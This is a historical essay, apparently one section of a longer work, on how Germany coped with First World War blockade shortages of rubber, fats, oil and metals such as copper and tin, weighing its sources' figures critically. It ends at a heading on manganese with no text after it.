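In the first months of the war, German buyers still bought rubber in London through neutral middlemen, who shipped it via the Netherlands. Britain stopped this in October 1914. According to *Rubber* (Gliech, 2015), these purchases covered industry's needs for a year. But the imports recorded for August to December equalled only eight weeks' supply at the 1913 rate, so industry must also have drawn on stocks or used much less.

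Three-quarters of the imports in 1916 came on one vessel, the *Deutschland*, a merchant submarine built to run the blockade. It made two round trips to the United States, bringing back 300 tonnes of rubber in September and 200 in December. Much of the first cargo travelled outside the pressure hull, in spaces open to the sea. A sister ship, the *Bremen*, disappeared on its first voyage, and American entry into the war closed the route in April 1917. Most of the rubber seized in 1918 came from the raider *Wolf*, which had taken 174 tonnes from Allied ships.

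In 1915 Britain was short of binoculars and negotiated through Swiss intermediaries to trade rubber for German binoculars. Historians disagree about whether the exchange took place. Germany's recorded rubber imports that year were only 260 tonnes, so any British delivery must have been small, unless officials kept it out of the statistics.

### Doing without, reclaiming and extending

Germany responded mainly by using far less rubber. The next table uses Morris's figures to estimate the reduction. It counts only 60 percent of the weight of reclaimed rubber, a correction he cites for the 1930s, because the rest is not rubber. The estimate assumes that factories before the war used as much reclaimed rubber as they made.

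| Tonnes of rubber per month | Before the war | August 1916 to December 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1,380 | 30 |
| Reclaimed | 330 | 260 |
| Methyl | 0 | 55 |
| Total | 1,710 | 345 |

On this estimate, industry had about a fifth as much rubber as before the war. Consumption inside Germany fell less, because some of the pre-war rubber had gone into exported goods.

The largest saving of rubber was on wheels. Pneumatic tyres were still fairly new, and most vehicles went back to metal or wooden rims. Inventors also offered sprung steel tyres and, for bicycles, rattan tyres, which one inventor praised as light, elastic and quiet. According to *A World Without Rubber* (2021), many alternatives were noisy and uncomfortable, and the metal ones destroyed roads. Austria eventually limited traffic on paved roads to 9 km/h to reduce the damage. Germany banned private motoring in the spring of 1915.

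Reclaimed rubber contributed the most material. The best process, which the American chemist Arthur Marks patented in 1899, heated scrap under pressure in a solution of sodium hydroxide. This destroyed the fabric in old tyres and left rubber that could be shaped again. German firms made 6,568 tonnes in the year before the war, or about 547 a month. Between August 1916 and December 1918 they made an average of 305 tonnes a month, a fall of 44 percent. They used 430 tonnes a month and drew the difference from stocks, which fell from 6,354 tonnes to 2,689. Morris puts the fall in production at about 20 percent, which fits the fall in use instead.

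Reclaiming made old rubber last longer, but it could not replace a supply of new rubber. The process needed scrap, some of which came from occupied territory and neutral countries, and nobody could reclaim the same rubber indefinitely. To make tyres, manufacturers also had to blend reclaimed rubber with new rubber. The lack of new rubber probably explains why 2,689 tonnes of reclaimed rubber were still in store at the end of the war, when 162 tonnes of raw rubber were left.

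Manufacturers also added more factice, a rubbery solid made from vegetable oil, usually rapeseed. Heating the oil with sulphur to 200 °C gave a brown form, and a sulphur-chlorine compound gave a white one. Factice had long been a cheap extender, making up around 10 percent of a rubber mix. At that share, wartime factories would have used roughly 50 tonnes a month, about the same as their supply of methyl rubber. Morris has no doubt that the share rose during the war, in which case they used slightly more factice than methyl rubber. But this shifted the shortage from rubber to food, since rapeseed oil was also eaten and Germany had imported almost all its vegetable fats and oils.

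### How Bayer made methyl rubber

Natural rubber consists of very long chains of a small molecule called isoprene. Bayer began trying to make it in 1906, after a sharp rise in the price of natural rubber, and in 1909 its chemist Fritz Hofmann succeeded in linking isoprene into a rubber. Isoprene was expensive, so the company turned to methylisoprene, which has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms. Chemists could make it from acetone, a common solvent, in two steps. First, aluminium makes two acetone molecules join and take up hydrogen, forming pinacol. The pinacol then loses water:

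2 C₃H₆O + 2 H → C₆H₁₄O₂

C₆H₁₄O₂ → C₆H₁₀ + 2 H₂O

The tyre maker Continental tried the product, methyl rubber, in a blend with natural rubber. In 1912, while Bayer's head, Carl Duisberg, was announcing methyl rubber's success in New York, Continental discovered that air quickly attacked it. Lumps fell off the tyres. In cold weather the tyres went flat on one side if a car stood for long, so some owners jacked their cars up. Meanwhile, new Asian plantations were bringing down the price of natural rubber, from a peak of 12 shillings and 9 pence a pound in 1910 to 2 shillings in 1913, and Bayer gave up the business.

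The outbreak of war did not revive synthetic rubber at once, because the armed forces needed both acetone and aluminium. PSLC's *Making Methyl Isoprene the German Way* describes how chemists then made acetone from coal and lime. They heated the two to make calcium carbide, added water to get acetylene, and turned that into acetic acid and then acetone. Bayer had also tried fermenting potatoes, but stopped when acetone from acetylene became cheap.

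Carbide was also the raw material for cyanamide, so rubber now competed with fixed nitrogen for it. By the reaction equations, a tonne of methyl rubber needs at least 3.1 tonnes of carbide. At its peak output of about 110 tonnes of rubber a month, Bayer would have needed some 340 tonnes of carbide a month, only 5 percent of what cyanamide makers were using in 1918.

The last step, linking the methylisoprene into chains, took longest. Bayer put the liquid in barrels with a little finished rubber as a seed and left it for several months, until it turned into a white mass like cauliflower. At ordinary temperatures the molecules join slowly, and the firm had no good way to speed this up without harming the product. If the liquid stood for four months, making 88 tonnes a month meant keeping about 350 tonnes in barrels. Bayer called the resulting rubber grade H, for *hart* (hard).

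The soft grade, W for *weich*, formed somewhat faster, at 70 °C. Workers had to dig the yellow material out of the vessel. It was only a tenth as strong as natural rubber. The heat probably contributed to the weakness, since chains that form at a higher temperature are usually shorter.

Bayer made 120 kg of methyl rubber in 1915. It opened a new plant at Leverkusen in 1917 and by the summer of 1918 was making over 110 tonnes a month, equal to about 8 percent of Germany's pre-war rubber imports. That summer the KRA proposed two more plants, which would have raised output to 450 tonnes a month, but the war ended before anyone could build them.

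Many writers, including Wood, give a wartime total of 2,500 tonnes of synthetic rubber. Morris puts it at about 1,750. He noticed that some authors write "nearly" 2,500 and others "over" 2,500, usually without a source, and he traces the number to an article that Hofmann published in 1928. Hofmann had left Bayer by then and probably couldn't check the records. Morris's total fits the production statistics, which show 1,311 tonnes of the hard grade and 347 of the soft between July 1916 and the end of 1918. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives over 24,000 tonnes, which is impossible because making that much would have taken eighteen years even at the peak rate of 1918.

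### Battery cases and tyres

The hard grade worked acceptably in battery cases. Manufacturers made these from ebonite, rubber hardened with a large amount of sulphur, so methyl rubber's poor elasticity did little harm. The rubber maker Clouth in Cologne and the battery maker Wilhelm Hagen in Soest showed that ebonite made from methyl rubber was adequate, which mattered to the navy because submarines ran on batteries when submerged. The hard grade made up almost four-fifths by weight of the methyl rubber in the production statistics. Methyl rubber's bad reputation comes mostly from the smaller part that went into tyres.

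For tyres, the Peters Union company mixed methyl rubber with reclaimed rubber. According to Gliech, truck tyres made with methyl rubber needed replacing after 2,000 km. (Morris gives the same figure, but takes it from Gliech.) That distance is 67 hours of driving at 30 km/h, the average speed of a German motor column. The army used these tyres because it had nothing better. A Bayer report of January 1918 shows that the company knew its rubber was far inferior to natural rubber and cost three times as much.

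Other uses fell between these two. BASF made a third grade, mainly for insulating cables, by using sodium to link the molecules. It was as weak as Bayer's soft grade but easier to work. The German gas mask of 1915 was mainly rubber-coated cloth, which is gas-tight, but the models of 1917 and 1918 were mostly leather. Germany had also imported hides before the war, so the change eased the shortage of rubber but worsened the shortage of leather.

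In 1914 BASF had a working ammonia plant and Bayer had already made methyl rubber on an industrial scale, so Germany's greater success with nitrogen did not come from starting with a more advanced process. BASF's remaining problems were in its equipment, and its ammonia was as good as any other, whereas Bayer's main problem was the rubber itself. Larger plants would only have produced more of a poor material. Bayer improved the rubber somewhat by adding toluidine and dimethylaniline, two dye-industry products that softened it and slowed the damage from air.

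### The effect on motor transport

The German army began the war with few trucks. *Trucks*, a page on its motor transport in 1914, counts 9,639 registered in Germany and estimates that the army requisitioned about 2,000 on mobilisation. A column of 17 trucks with trailers could carry 102 tonnes, almost twice as much as a heavy horse-drawn column of 62 wagons.

When Germany launched its last great offensives in the west in the spring of 1918, it had 23,000 trucks to the Allies' 100,000, according to World History Encyclopedia. Rubber explains little of this difference. German manufacturers built only 2,239 trucks in 1914, while the American car industry built 543,000 vehicles. The German High Command had also planned around railways and, in Gliech's account, recognised the importance of trucks only in the second half of the war.

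The shortage did more to limit what each truck could do. History Hit's *12 Facts About Kaiserschlacht* notes that German motor transport often ran on iron tyres in spring 1918, when horses were scarce too. Iron tyres made trucks less usable in mud and wore out their engines and bodies. By November the army had 25,000 trucks, but Trans.info's *History of transport* reports that most stood idle for lack of fuel and rubber. It is hard to say how much of that was due to rubber. Some vehicles did have rubber tyres, including a lorry and a bus that carried a Commercial Motor writer travelling under German guard.

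The Allies had no comparable problem. The United States bought 40 percent of the world's rubber in 1914 and about 70 percent in 1918. In 1918 the American firm Goodyear made 4,000 truck tyres a day, enough to put four new tyres on every German army truck in just over three weeks.

### What Buna owed to methyl rubber

Bayer kept its plant running until June 1919, partly because the Allies did not lift the blockade immediately, but mainly because methylisoprene was still slowly turning into rubber in the vessels. With plantation rubber available again, customers had no reason to buy synthetic rubber, which was worse and cost three times as much.

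Research resumed in 1925 because the price of rubber soared that July, after Britain had restricted exports from Malaya to protect its growers. Bayer, BASF and Hoechst were then merging into IG Farben, which chose a simpler molecule, butadiene, as its starting material. It used sodium to link the butadiene molecules, as BASF had done with methylisoprene, and named the result Buna, from *Butadien* and *Natrium* (sodium). This rubber was also weak. IG Farben made the useful version, Buna S, by combining butadiene with styrene in an emulsion in water, without sodium. Buna S was strong enough for tyres but too hard for existing machinery. In 1937, 28 years after Hofmann's first synthetic rubber, IG Farben solved this problem by heating Buna S in air to soften it.

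Gliech credits the wartime work with advancing the research that led to Buna. Morris argues that Buna owed little to it technically, and his case is stronger because it rests on details. Buna's starting material and the process that succeeded were both new, and four of the leading researchers joined the company only between 1925 and 1927. IG Farben largely learned from methyl rubber what to avoid, though methyl rubber was part of the reason antioxidants came into general use in rubber.

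Methyl rubber had a larger political influence on the later synthetic rubber programme. Many Germans remembered it with pride, and Hitler believed that it had helped keep the war effort going. IG Farben would have been content to make a profitable speciality rubber on a small scale, but Hitler wanted mass production. In September 1935 he unexpectedly announced that Germany would build a synthetic rubber factory. In 1943 IG Farben made 110,500 tonnes of Buna S, about 63 times as much as all the methyl rubber made during the First World War.

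## Fats: glycerine replaced, food not

Before the war, Germans used fat for food, soap, machine grease and glycerine for explosives. The blockade cut the supply for all these uses. Chemists found another source of glycerine and ways to make soap with less fat, but no substitute for fat as food.

The requirements for a substitute depend on its use. As Vaupel points out, a lubricant needs the right viscosity and must not foam or corrode metal. A food has to supply energy and essential nutrients in a form the body can use. Chemists trying to replace a single import therefore faced several different problems, some much harder than others.

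### The missing fat and the slaughter of the pigs

Before the war Germany imported about 760,000 of the 1.86 million tonnes of fat it used each year. If people had eaten all the imported fat, it would have supplied about 280 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day.

Much of the home-produced fat depended on imported fodder. The historian Ulrike Thoms, in a chapter of Vaupel's volume, reports that 95 percent of feed barley came from Russia, and much of it went to pigs. In October 1914 the government banned farmers from feeding animals grain that could be milled into flour. A livestock count then showed far more pigs than the remaining fodder could support, and early in 1915 the authorities ordered the slaughter of five million. The herd fell from about 25 million in 1914 to 17 million in 1915.

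The slaughter, which Germans called the *Schweinemord* ("murder of the pigs"), flooded the market with tinned meat, and prices fell. Prices then rose so steeply that the government capped the price of pork at the end of 1915, and an active black market followed.

The slaughter was easier to defend as a way to save calories than as a way to save fat. Pigs ate potatoes and grain that people could have eaten, and returned only part of the calories as meat and lard. The physiologist Nathan Zuntz recommended mass slaughter for this reason. Denmark followed similar advice from the nutritional reformer Mikkel Hindhede, with excellent results according to Thoms. But pigs were one of Germany's main domestic sources of fat, and fewer pigs meant less lard for years.

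### Glycerine from sugar

A fat molecule consists of three fatty acids attached to one molecule of glycerine. Soap makers split the two apart, turn the fatty acids into soap and recover the glycerine, about a tenth of the fat's weight. When they had less fat, they also produced less glycerine, which explosives makers needed for nitroglycerine and drug makers also used.

Yeast offered another source of glycerine. Louis Pasteur had noticed in the nineteenth century that yeast makes a little glycerine when it turns sugar into alcohol. In 1911 the biochemist Carl Neuberg began to investigate why, and found that certain additives raised the amount. During the war, Wilhelm Connstein and Karl Lüdecke developed fermentation into an industrial method, which became known as the Protol process after propanetriol, the chemical name for glycerine.

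Vaupel writes that all glycerine production in Germany and Austria-Hungary relied on this process from 1916 to 1918. "All" is probably too strong, since soap makers still split some fat. The usual figure for German output is about 1,000 tonnes a month. Making that much glycerine from fat would have required splitting about 120,000 tonnes of fat a year.

The process shifted a small part of the shortage from fat to sugar, which people could have eaten. Sugar can yield at most about half its weight in glycerine, so 12,000 tonnes of glycerine a year required at least 24,000 tonnes of sugar, or about one gram (4 kcal) per German per day. Even if the factories used five times that minimum, they would have taken about 20 kcal per person per day, less than half the energy in the fat they would otherwise have needed. Germany had also been a large exporter of beet sugar before the war.

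The substitute passed the other tests as well. Glycerine from yeast is the same substance as glycerine from fat, so explosives makers didn't have to change their product. But Vaupel calls the process uneconomic, and German manufacturers gave it up after the war, returning to it only between 1935 and 1945. She thinks the experience helped make German chemists sceptical of biological methods in general, a prejudice the country's industry had to overcome in the 1970s.

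American chemists developed a similar process in secret and tested it on a large scale at Aurora, Illinois. Wartime demand for glycerine was enough to prompt this work even without a blockade. A newspaper report of December 1918, *A Discovery of War*, relays officials' view that the process was cheap and would revolutionise production, but fat remained the main source of glycerine. Chemists had no practical way to make it from anything other than fat or sugar until Shell developed a synthesis from petroleum in 1948.

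Two other attempts to replace glycerine came too late or failed, but both left useful products. Friedrich Bergius, head of research at the Essen firm Th. Goldschmidt, worked out how to synthesize ethylene glycol, a related alcohol that could replace glycerine in explosives. The glycol plant began production only in 1918 and kept stopping. After the war motorists bought glycol as antifreeze, still its best-known use.

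At BASF, Fritz Günther tried to synthesise glycerine and instead got an unknown compound that dissolved in water and foamed. The company patented it as a soap substitute under the name Nekal. It was the first synthetic detergent, but it became important to manufacturers only from 1928. During the war, manufacturers stretched soap with clay. Ordinary hard soap is about 60 percent fatty acids, while wartime soap typically had about 20 percent, so the fat for one bar made three. Each bar cleaned less, because the clay scoured a little but did not dissolve grease.

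### Margarine, fruit stones and salad oil without oil

Since about 1905, food manufacturers had been making margarine as a butter substitute by hardening liquid plant oil, which becomes solid when it takes up hydrogen over a catalyst. Vaupel considers margarine as nourishing as butter, though not as good to eat. But hardening required plant oil, and the blockade had cut off almost all of Germany's supply.

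Officials looked for domestic sources of oil and asked people to collect fruit stones. A clean, dry stone yields perhaps 5 percent of its weight in oil. At that rate, replacing the missing 760,000 tonnes would have taken 15 million tonnes of stones, more than half the weight of a normal German grain harvest. Closing even one percent of the gap would have taken 150,000 tonnes.

Other products imitated fat without containing any. The salad oil substitutes that Germans particularly disliked were mostly water, thickened with pectin and flavoured with herbs. They could coat a lettuce leaf but had almost no food value. Vaupel notes that similar dressings now sell at a premium to people trying to lose weight, so the product was not necessarily bad, but it was useless to people who were short of calories.

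The number of substitute foods on sale rose from about 1,200 at the beginning of 1917 to 10,000 in May 1918. Most were further versions of familiar products such as substitute coffee, egg powder and yeast extract, so the increase is poor evidence of inventiveness. War bread was an old remedy too. A regulation of December 1914 required bakers to add at least 5 parts of potato products to 95 of rye flour, and later versions changed the mix to suit what was available. The potatoes made the flour go further, but people could have eaten them anyway.

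### Fodder from straw, yeast and dead horses

Feeding animals on things that people couldn't eat was more promising. The government set up a War Committee for Substitute Fodder, which lent money to factories, bought their output and paid for feeding trials. The table uses Thoms's figures to compare the committee's May 1916 forecasts with production in 1918.

| Fodder | Forecast for 1917 (tonnes) | Output in 1918 (tonnes) |
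|---|---|---|
| Treated straw | 100,000–500,000 | 63,809 |
| Heather meal | 126,000 | 12,408 |
| Yeast | 72,000 | 2,528 |
| Tannery waste | 10,000–12,000 | 994 |
| Carcass meal | Hard to estimate | 42,000 |

The committee's total for 1918 was about 248,000 tonnes, or 4 percent of pre-war fodder imports by weight. The share was probably lower in feeding value, because treated straw and heather are poor replacements for barley.

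Yeast fell furthest short. The Institute for Fermentation in Berlin had a method for growing it on sugar and ammonium salts, which turned cheap nitrogen into protein. But the army wanted the nitrogen for explosives, and glycerine makers competed for the sugar. Dry yeast is about half protein. If people had eaten all of the 1918 output themselves, it would have met the country's protein needs for about eight hours.

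Carcass meal did much better. Renderers cooked dead animals and slaughterhouse waste under pressure, drew off the fat, and dried and ground the rest into meal. They had made only 1,500 tonnes of it in 1908, but output doubled between 1917 and 1918. Shortages still limited production. In April 1917 a committee member complained that knackers needed horses to collect the carcasses but could not get enough fodder to keep the horses alive.

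Rendering also produced fat. The committee expected 100 tonnes a year from the 130,000 army horses that died annually, 2,700 to 3,700 from better-run knackers' yards and 120 from slaughterhouse waste. The total was at most 3,920 tonnes, about half a percent of the missing fat imports, and it went to technical uses instead of food.

### Why chemists could not make food

Part of the difficulty was quantity. A year's glycerine came to about 12,000 tonnes, while Germans had used over 150 times as much fat. A catalyst can last for months in a factory and a battery case for years, but people need about the same amount of food again each day.

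The energy also has to come in molecules the body can digest. Coal and straw contain plenty of energy, but humans have no enzymes that can release it. During the war a few factories broke down wood into sugar, which people can digest, but the process used so much wood and energy that it was worthwhile only when nothing else was available. Under the Nazi government, chemists later made fat from coal, but Vaupel describes the process as uneconomic and some of its products as toxic. In 1914–1918 green plants were still the only practical way to make food energy on a national scale, and they needed land, labour and fertiliser.

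Calories alone would not have been enough, because the body also needs certain amino acids, the building blocks of protein, that it cannot make itself. The committee's trials with tannery waste illustrate the problem. The waste was about 60 percent protein by chemical analysis, which is very good for fodder, but most of it was the raw material of glue and gelatine, which lacks one essential amino acid and contains little of several others. Critics correctly said that it could reduce but not eliminate an animal's need for real protein. Some test animals also developed kidney trouble, so the committee recommended smaller rations.

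Vitamins were a further obstacle. American researchers had shown in 1913 that butter contained something young rats needed to grow, now called vitamin A. Nobody knew its structure, so chemists could hardly synthesise it.

### Lubricants and Romanian oil

Fats were easier to replace in machines than in food, but mineral oil was also scarce. In another chapter of Vaupel's volume, the historian Manfred Rasch gives the pre-war import figures.

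| Source | All mineral oil (tonnes a year) | Lubricants (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 700,000 | 102,000 |
| Austria-Hungary | 230,000 | 38,000 |
| Russia | 150,000 | 90,000 |
| Romania | 110,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 1,190,000 | 260,000 |

The United States and Russia had supplied almost three-quarters of Germany's imported lubricants. Germany's own wells produced about 150,000 tonnes of poor crude oil a year. Coke ovens, gasworks and lignite plants added tar oils, some of which refiners could make into lubricants. The authorities also saved oil by discouraging its use in lamps, which had used more than half of all mineral oil. Households changed to gas or electric light, though electric wiring required copper, which was also scarce.

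In 1913 Bergius patented a way of turning coal into oil with hydrogen under pressure. When war broke out, his laboratory had made only a few millilitres at a time, yet by the autumn of 1914 Goldschmidt was designing a plant to process nine tonnes a day, starting with heavy oil residues instead of coal. The plant did not help relieve the shortage.

Conquest did more for the oil supply. Romania joined the Allies in August 1916, and by the end of the year German and allied troops held its oilfields. Retreating forces had wrecked the wells, and according to Chancerel, Romanian output fell from 1.9 million tonnes in 1913 to 0.4 million in 1917. By 1918 it had recovered to 1.2 million, about equal to Germany's total pre-war imports of mineral oil, although Germany had to share it with its allies and with Romania itself. Military success also weakened the case for synthesis, and Vaupel notes that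 researchers interrupted their work on making oil from coal because it seemed unnecessary for a time.

### Rations and children's growth

The government first set maximum prices, and took control of grain distribution only in January 1915. Potatoes followed that October and the other staple foods in April 1916. Historians often reproduce the following estimates of official fat rations as a share of peacetime consumption.

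| Fat | July 1916 – June 1917 | July 1917 – June 1918 | July – December 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter | 22% | 21% | 28% |
| Lard | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| Vegetable fats | 39% | 41% | 17% |

These percentages describe entitlements, not what people ate. Farmers kept food for themselves, townspeople with money bought food on the black market, and shops could not always supply the full ration.

Children's heights and weights are more direct evidence. Weight responds quickly to hunger, while height reflects nutrition over several years. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, studied the nutrition of German children between 1914 and 1924. The full dataset contains measurements of about 600,000 children. Cox found severe malnutrition, worst among working-class children. Those children also recovered fastest after the war, helped by large shipments of food aid from Germany's former enemies.

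These results count against the claim that Germans invented or greatly exaggerated the hunger for political effect. They also differ by class. The blockade reduced the total amount of food, but prices, rationing and the black market determined which children went hungry.

### Counting the civilian dead

The number of deaths is much less certain. Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 civilian deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition. 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses* (2014) describes figures for civilian deaths as far more conjectural than those for soldiers and dependent on how one defines the terms.

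The best-known estimate of civilian deaths from the blockade, about 763,000, comes from the German health office in December 1918. Its officials compared civilian deaths in each war year with those in 1913 and attributed the whole increase to the blockade: 88,000 deaths in 1915, 121,000 in 1916, 260,000 in 1917 and 294,000 in 1918. *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919* (Cundy, 2015) reports that the British official history later gave a similar total of more than 750,000. That isn't independent confirmation if the British historian relied on the German count.

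A German study of 1928 produced a lower estimate. *Blockade of Germany (1914–1919)* quotes a later work based on it, which put civilian deaths "traceable to the war" at 424,000, plus about 200,000 from influenza. "Traceable to the war" is broader than "caused by the blockade", since war can also kill civilians through overwork, cold and a lack of doctors. Influenza brings the total to about 624,000, so much of the gap between the two estimates comes from how they treat the epidemic. Influenza also killed large numbers in well-fed countries, so it is hard to blame most of those deaths on hunger.

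Comparison with 1913 has other flaws, some of which make the estimated toll too low. Far fewer babies were born during the war, so fewer died in infancy, which hid some of the extra deaths among older people. Death rates had also been falling before 1914 and might have kept falling in peacetime.

### How much was due to the blockade

On a rough estimate, lost imports explain a little over half of the fall in a townsperson's official fat supply. Without any imports, Germany would still have had 59 percent of its pre-war supply if home production had held up, a drop of 41 percentage points. The rations of 1917–18 averaged perhaps a quarter of peacetime consumption, a drop of about 75 points. The rest of the fall came from lower production at home and from the share that went to the army, farmers and the black market. The blockade also caused some of the fall in home production, because it had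 stopped fodder imports.

The blockade's direct effect was smaller for food as a whole than for fats, because only about a fifth of Germany's calories had come from abroad. Poor harvests at home mattered more, and the army's demands and the blockade both contributed to them.

Avoidable policy failures made matters worse. The War Food Office, meant to coordinate supplies nationally, was not set up until May 1916, and municipalities kept the last word on distribution, so rations varied widely from place to place. Officials also resisted unwelcome advice. When Zuntz published a pamphlet in 1915 arguing that people needed less protein than experts had assumed, members of the fodder committee objected that a professor at a state institute should not oppose projects the state supported, and they arranged for friendly authors to answer him. The committee also had a financial interest in its products,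 buying one tannery-waste feed at 52 marks per 100 kg and selling it at 56.

No similar calculation is possible for deaths, because the causes reinforced one another. More than 70 percent of the extra deaths in the health office's figures fell in 1917 and 1918. By then the blockade was at its tightest, but the Hindenburg Programme was also drawing coal, transport and labour into arms production. Chancerel attributes Germany's economic collapse mainly to the demands of the arms industry, and Kramer regards the causal link between the blockade and civilian mortality as an open question. Hardly any of the extra deaths would have occurred if Germany had been at peace and trading freely, but that comparison measures the effect of the whole war, not just the blockade.

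The Allies are more clearly responsible for the months after the Armistice, when the German army no longer needed shells. They did not lift the blockade completely until Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 (*Starving Them Out*, Dublin Review of Books, 2018). Even then, Germany's domestic food came from a harvest grown under wartime conditions.

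## Metals, cotton and sulphur: saving, redesign and knock-on shortages

Chemists could turn sugar into glycerine because both consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. They could not make copper or manganese this way, because these are elements and no chemical reaction turns one element into another. A country that can no longer import a metal can do what Germany did: mine poorer ore at home, melt down things already made of the metal, use less of it in each product, and redesign products to use other metals.

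### Copper from roofs, kettles and bells

In 1913 Germany used about 260,000 tonnes of copper and produced 25,000, according to a chapter by the historian Helmut Maier in Vaupel's volume. Many in Britain expected a copper shortage to force Germany to give in. Mining could not close the gap, because German output peaked at 45,000 tonnes in 1916 and 1917.

Copper lasts for decades and is easy to melt down, so goods already in Germany were a much larger supply. Roofs, kettles, brewing vats, tram wires and other items contained at least a million tonnes, or about four years' peacetime consumption. The German general staff is unlikely to have encouraged copper roofs as a hidden war reserve, a suspicion mentioned in an American report, since the government had stockpiled no other raw material.

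In 1915 the authorities began to requisition household goods made of copper, brass and nickel, and in 1917 they took church bells. Bell bronze is about four-fifths copper and one-fifth tin, so the bells supplied both metals. Austria-Hungary also melted down its bells, and Weitensfelder mentions a Patriotic War Metal Collection committee there.

The table combines Maier's figures to estimate how much copper Germany had between May 1915 and the end of 1917.

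| Source | Tonnes of copper |
|---|---|
| Stocks in May 1915 | 90,000 |
| German production, May 1915 to December 1917 | 113,000 |
| Old metal reprocessed by January 1918 | 91,000 |
| Deliveries through neutral countries in 1915 | 23,000 |
| Total | 317,000 |

The total includes some metal that arrived before May 1915 and leaves out what the army later seized abroad. The army's ordnance department used 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes of copper a month at first. At that rate the supply would have run out in the second half of 1917, even if the navy, railways and power stations had used none. But by mid-1917 the department had cut its use to 5,000 tonnes a month while munitions output rose.

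About 30 percent of the copper Germany used in the war came from goods made before it, and the army also seized a great deal of copper and brass in Belgium, northern France and western Russia. The former head of the KRA's metals reporting office left out both sources when, after the war, he attributed the survival of the metal supply "exclusively" to thrift and the switch to less scarce materials.

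### Aluminium, zinc and iron in electrical equipment

The electrical industry used 46 percent of Germany's copper in 1913. Any metal can carry current, but a poorer conductor wastes more energy as heat unless the wire is thicker. The next table compares the pure metals, and its last column gives the weight of a wire with the same length and resistance as a copper one.

| Metal | Conductivity (copper = 100) | Weight needed (copper = 1) |
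|---|---|---|
| Copper | 100 | 1 |
| Aluminium | 61 | 0.5 |
| Zinc | 28 | 2.8 |
| Iron | 17 | 5 |

Aluminium was the best replacement, but Germany had little of it. Zinc was easier to get because domestic sources had met 72 percent of pre-war demand. Iron was the easiest to get.

Zinc was a poor substitute for copper in electric motors. In 1916–17 Siemens-Schuckert used 123 tonnes of zinc in 1,335 motors and saved 93 tonnes of copper. It used only 1.3 tonnes of zinc for each tonne of copper saved, less than half the amount needed to match copper's resistance. The motors were 8 percent less efficient and needed 360 tonnes more iron, probably because the thicker windings took up more room. Their users therefore needed more electricity, and usually more coal, for the same work. Zinc conductors also tended to melt through, because the current changed the metal's crystal structure.

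Some changes had few drawbacks. The Great Berlin Tramway made its overhead-line fittings from iron instead of brass, which saved 15 tonnes of copper a year. German tramways also looked for a new material for the part that slides along the overhead wire. Pure zinc failed and aluminium was too soft, but carbon lasted much longer than aluminium and wore the wire less. Engineers expected to keep using it.

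Before the war, Germany's only aluminium smelter made about 1,000 tonnes a year. From 1915 the War Ministry had others built, which could make 30,000 tonnes a year by the end of the war. Switzerland supplied 39,000 tonnes between 1915 and 1919. Maier cites German consumption of 74,900 tonnes in 1918, but new metal can account for only about half of that. The rest must have been scrap or captured metal, unless the figure is wrong.

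Smelters make aluminium by passing a current through dissolved aluminium oxide. Each aluminium atom takes up three electrons, so a tonne of metal requires about 3 million ampere-hours. At roughly 7 volts, typical of smelting cells at the time, that is 21,000 kWh. A full year's output of 30,000 tonnes would have needed about 630 million kWh, equal to a constant load of 72 megawatts. If power stations burned 3 kg of brown coal per kWh, the smelters would have needed about 1.9 million tonnes a year, less than 1 percent of German coal production. But they also needed new power stations, which took scarce labour and equipment to build.

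Workshops found aluminium harder to handle than copper. It was difficult to solder, and poor joints in electrical equipment corroded or overheated. Wartime German aluminium was only about 98 percent pure, and sheet rolled from remelted scrap often cracked. But aluminium worked well in power lines, and transformer makers used it successfully even in very large units.

Most German manufacturers returned to copper when they could. By August 1920, the main cable works of the electrical company AEG was using as much copper as before. The wartime shortage had shown German engineers that aluminium lines worked, but not that they were worth the price. In early 1921, aluminium cost 50% more than copper. The United States, which had no copper shortage, had over 300,000 miles of aluminium cable by 1930. Germany switched on that scale only after the Nazi government banned copper in new overhead lines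 in 1934.

### Redesigning munitions and ships

The largest military use of copper was the driving band, a soft ring round an artillery shell that grips the spiral grooves in the barrel and makes the shell spin. Zinc was soft enough to replace copper, but hot gas from the propellant damaged it, so designers added a narrow copper ring behind the zinc as a shield. Such changes saved about 80 percent of the copper in a band.

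The table gives other examples from Maier's chapter.

| Product | Usual material | Replacement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving bands | Copper | Zinc with a copper ring, later soft iron | Iron wore out barrels |
| Shell fuzes | Brass | Aluminium or zinc alloys, later iron and steel | Uneven zinc quality, redesign needed |
| Rifle cartridge cases | Brass | Steel | More jams |
| Propellers of submarines and torpedo boats | Bronze | Steel | Corrosion, lower speed, more repairs |
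| Ships' condenser tubes | Bronze, 98% copper | Brass, 62% copper | None reported |

Only the shortage made the navy test brass, a cheaper alloy than bronze, for condenser tubes, which turn a steam engine's exhaust back into water. Some of the brass tubes unexpectedly lasted longer than the bronze ones, and they did not need a tin coating. The navy had been paying for more copper than the tubes required.

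By the end of the war, the main procurement office was using about an eighth as much copper per finished article. If its total use had halved, as the ordnance department's did, it could have made four times as many articles. In early 1919 the war company for metals still had about 100,000 tonnes in stock, enough for twenty months at the army's mid-1917 rate.

### Tin and nickel

Germany had only 4,500 tonnes of tin in mid-1915. Before the war, manufacturers had used more than 10,000 tonnes a year of an alloy containing 60 to 80 percent tin to line bearings, the supports in which axles and shafts turn. Bearings alone had therefore taken at least 6,000 tonnes of tin a year. The railways switched from an alloy with 80 percent tin to one that was mostly lead, with 10 percent tin, and performed about 30 percent worse. Wartime work also produced a better alloy, made of lead hardened with small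 amounts of other metals, which the German railways had fitted to all their wagons by the second half of the 1920s.

Germany used nickel in armour and gun steel, and saved it mostly by giving it up elsewhere. The mint, for example, switched its 5- and 10-pfennig coins from copper and nickel to iron and zinc. The merchant submarine *Deutschland* also brought back nickel, along with tin and rubber.

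Arthur Kessner, an engineer who edited a handbook on German raw materials, called zinc and iron the only "rescue metals" for replacing copper, tin, nickel and aluminium. Iron in turn depended on manganese.

### Manganese: cleaner steel with less of it

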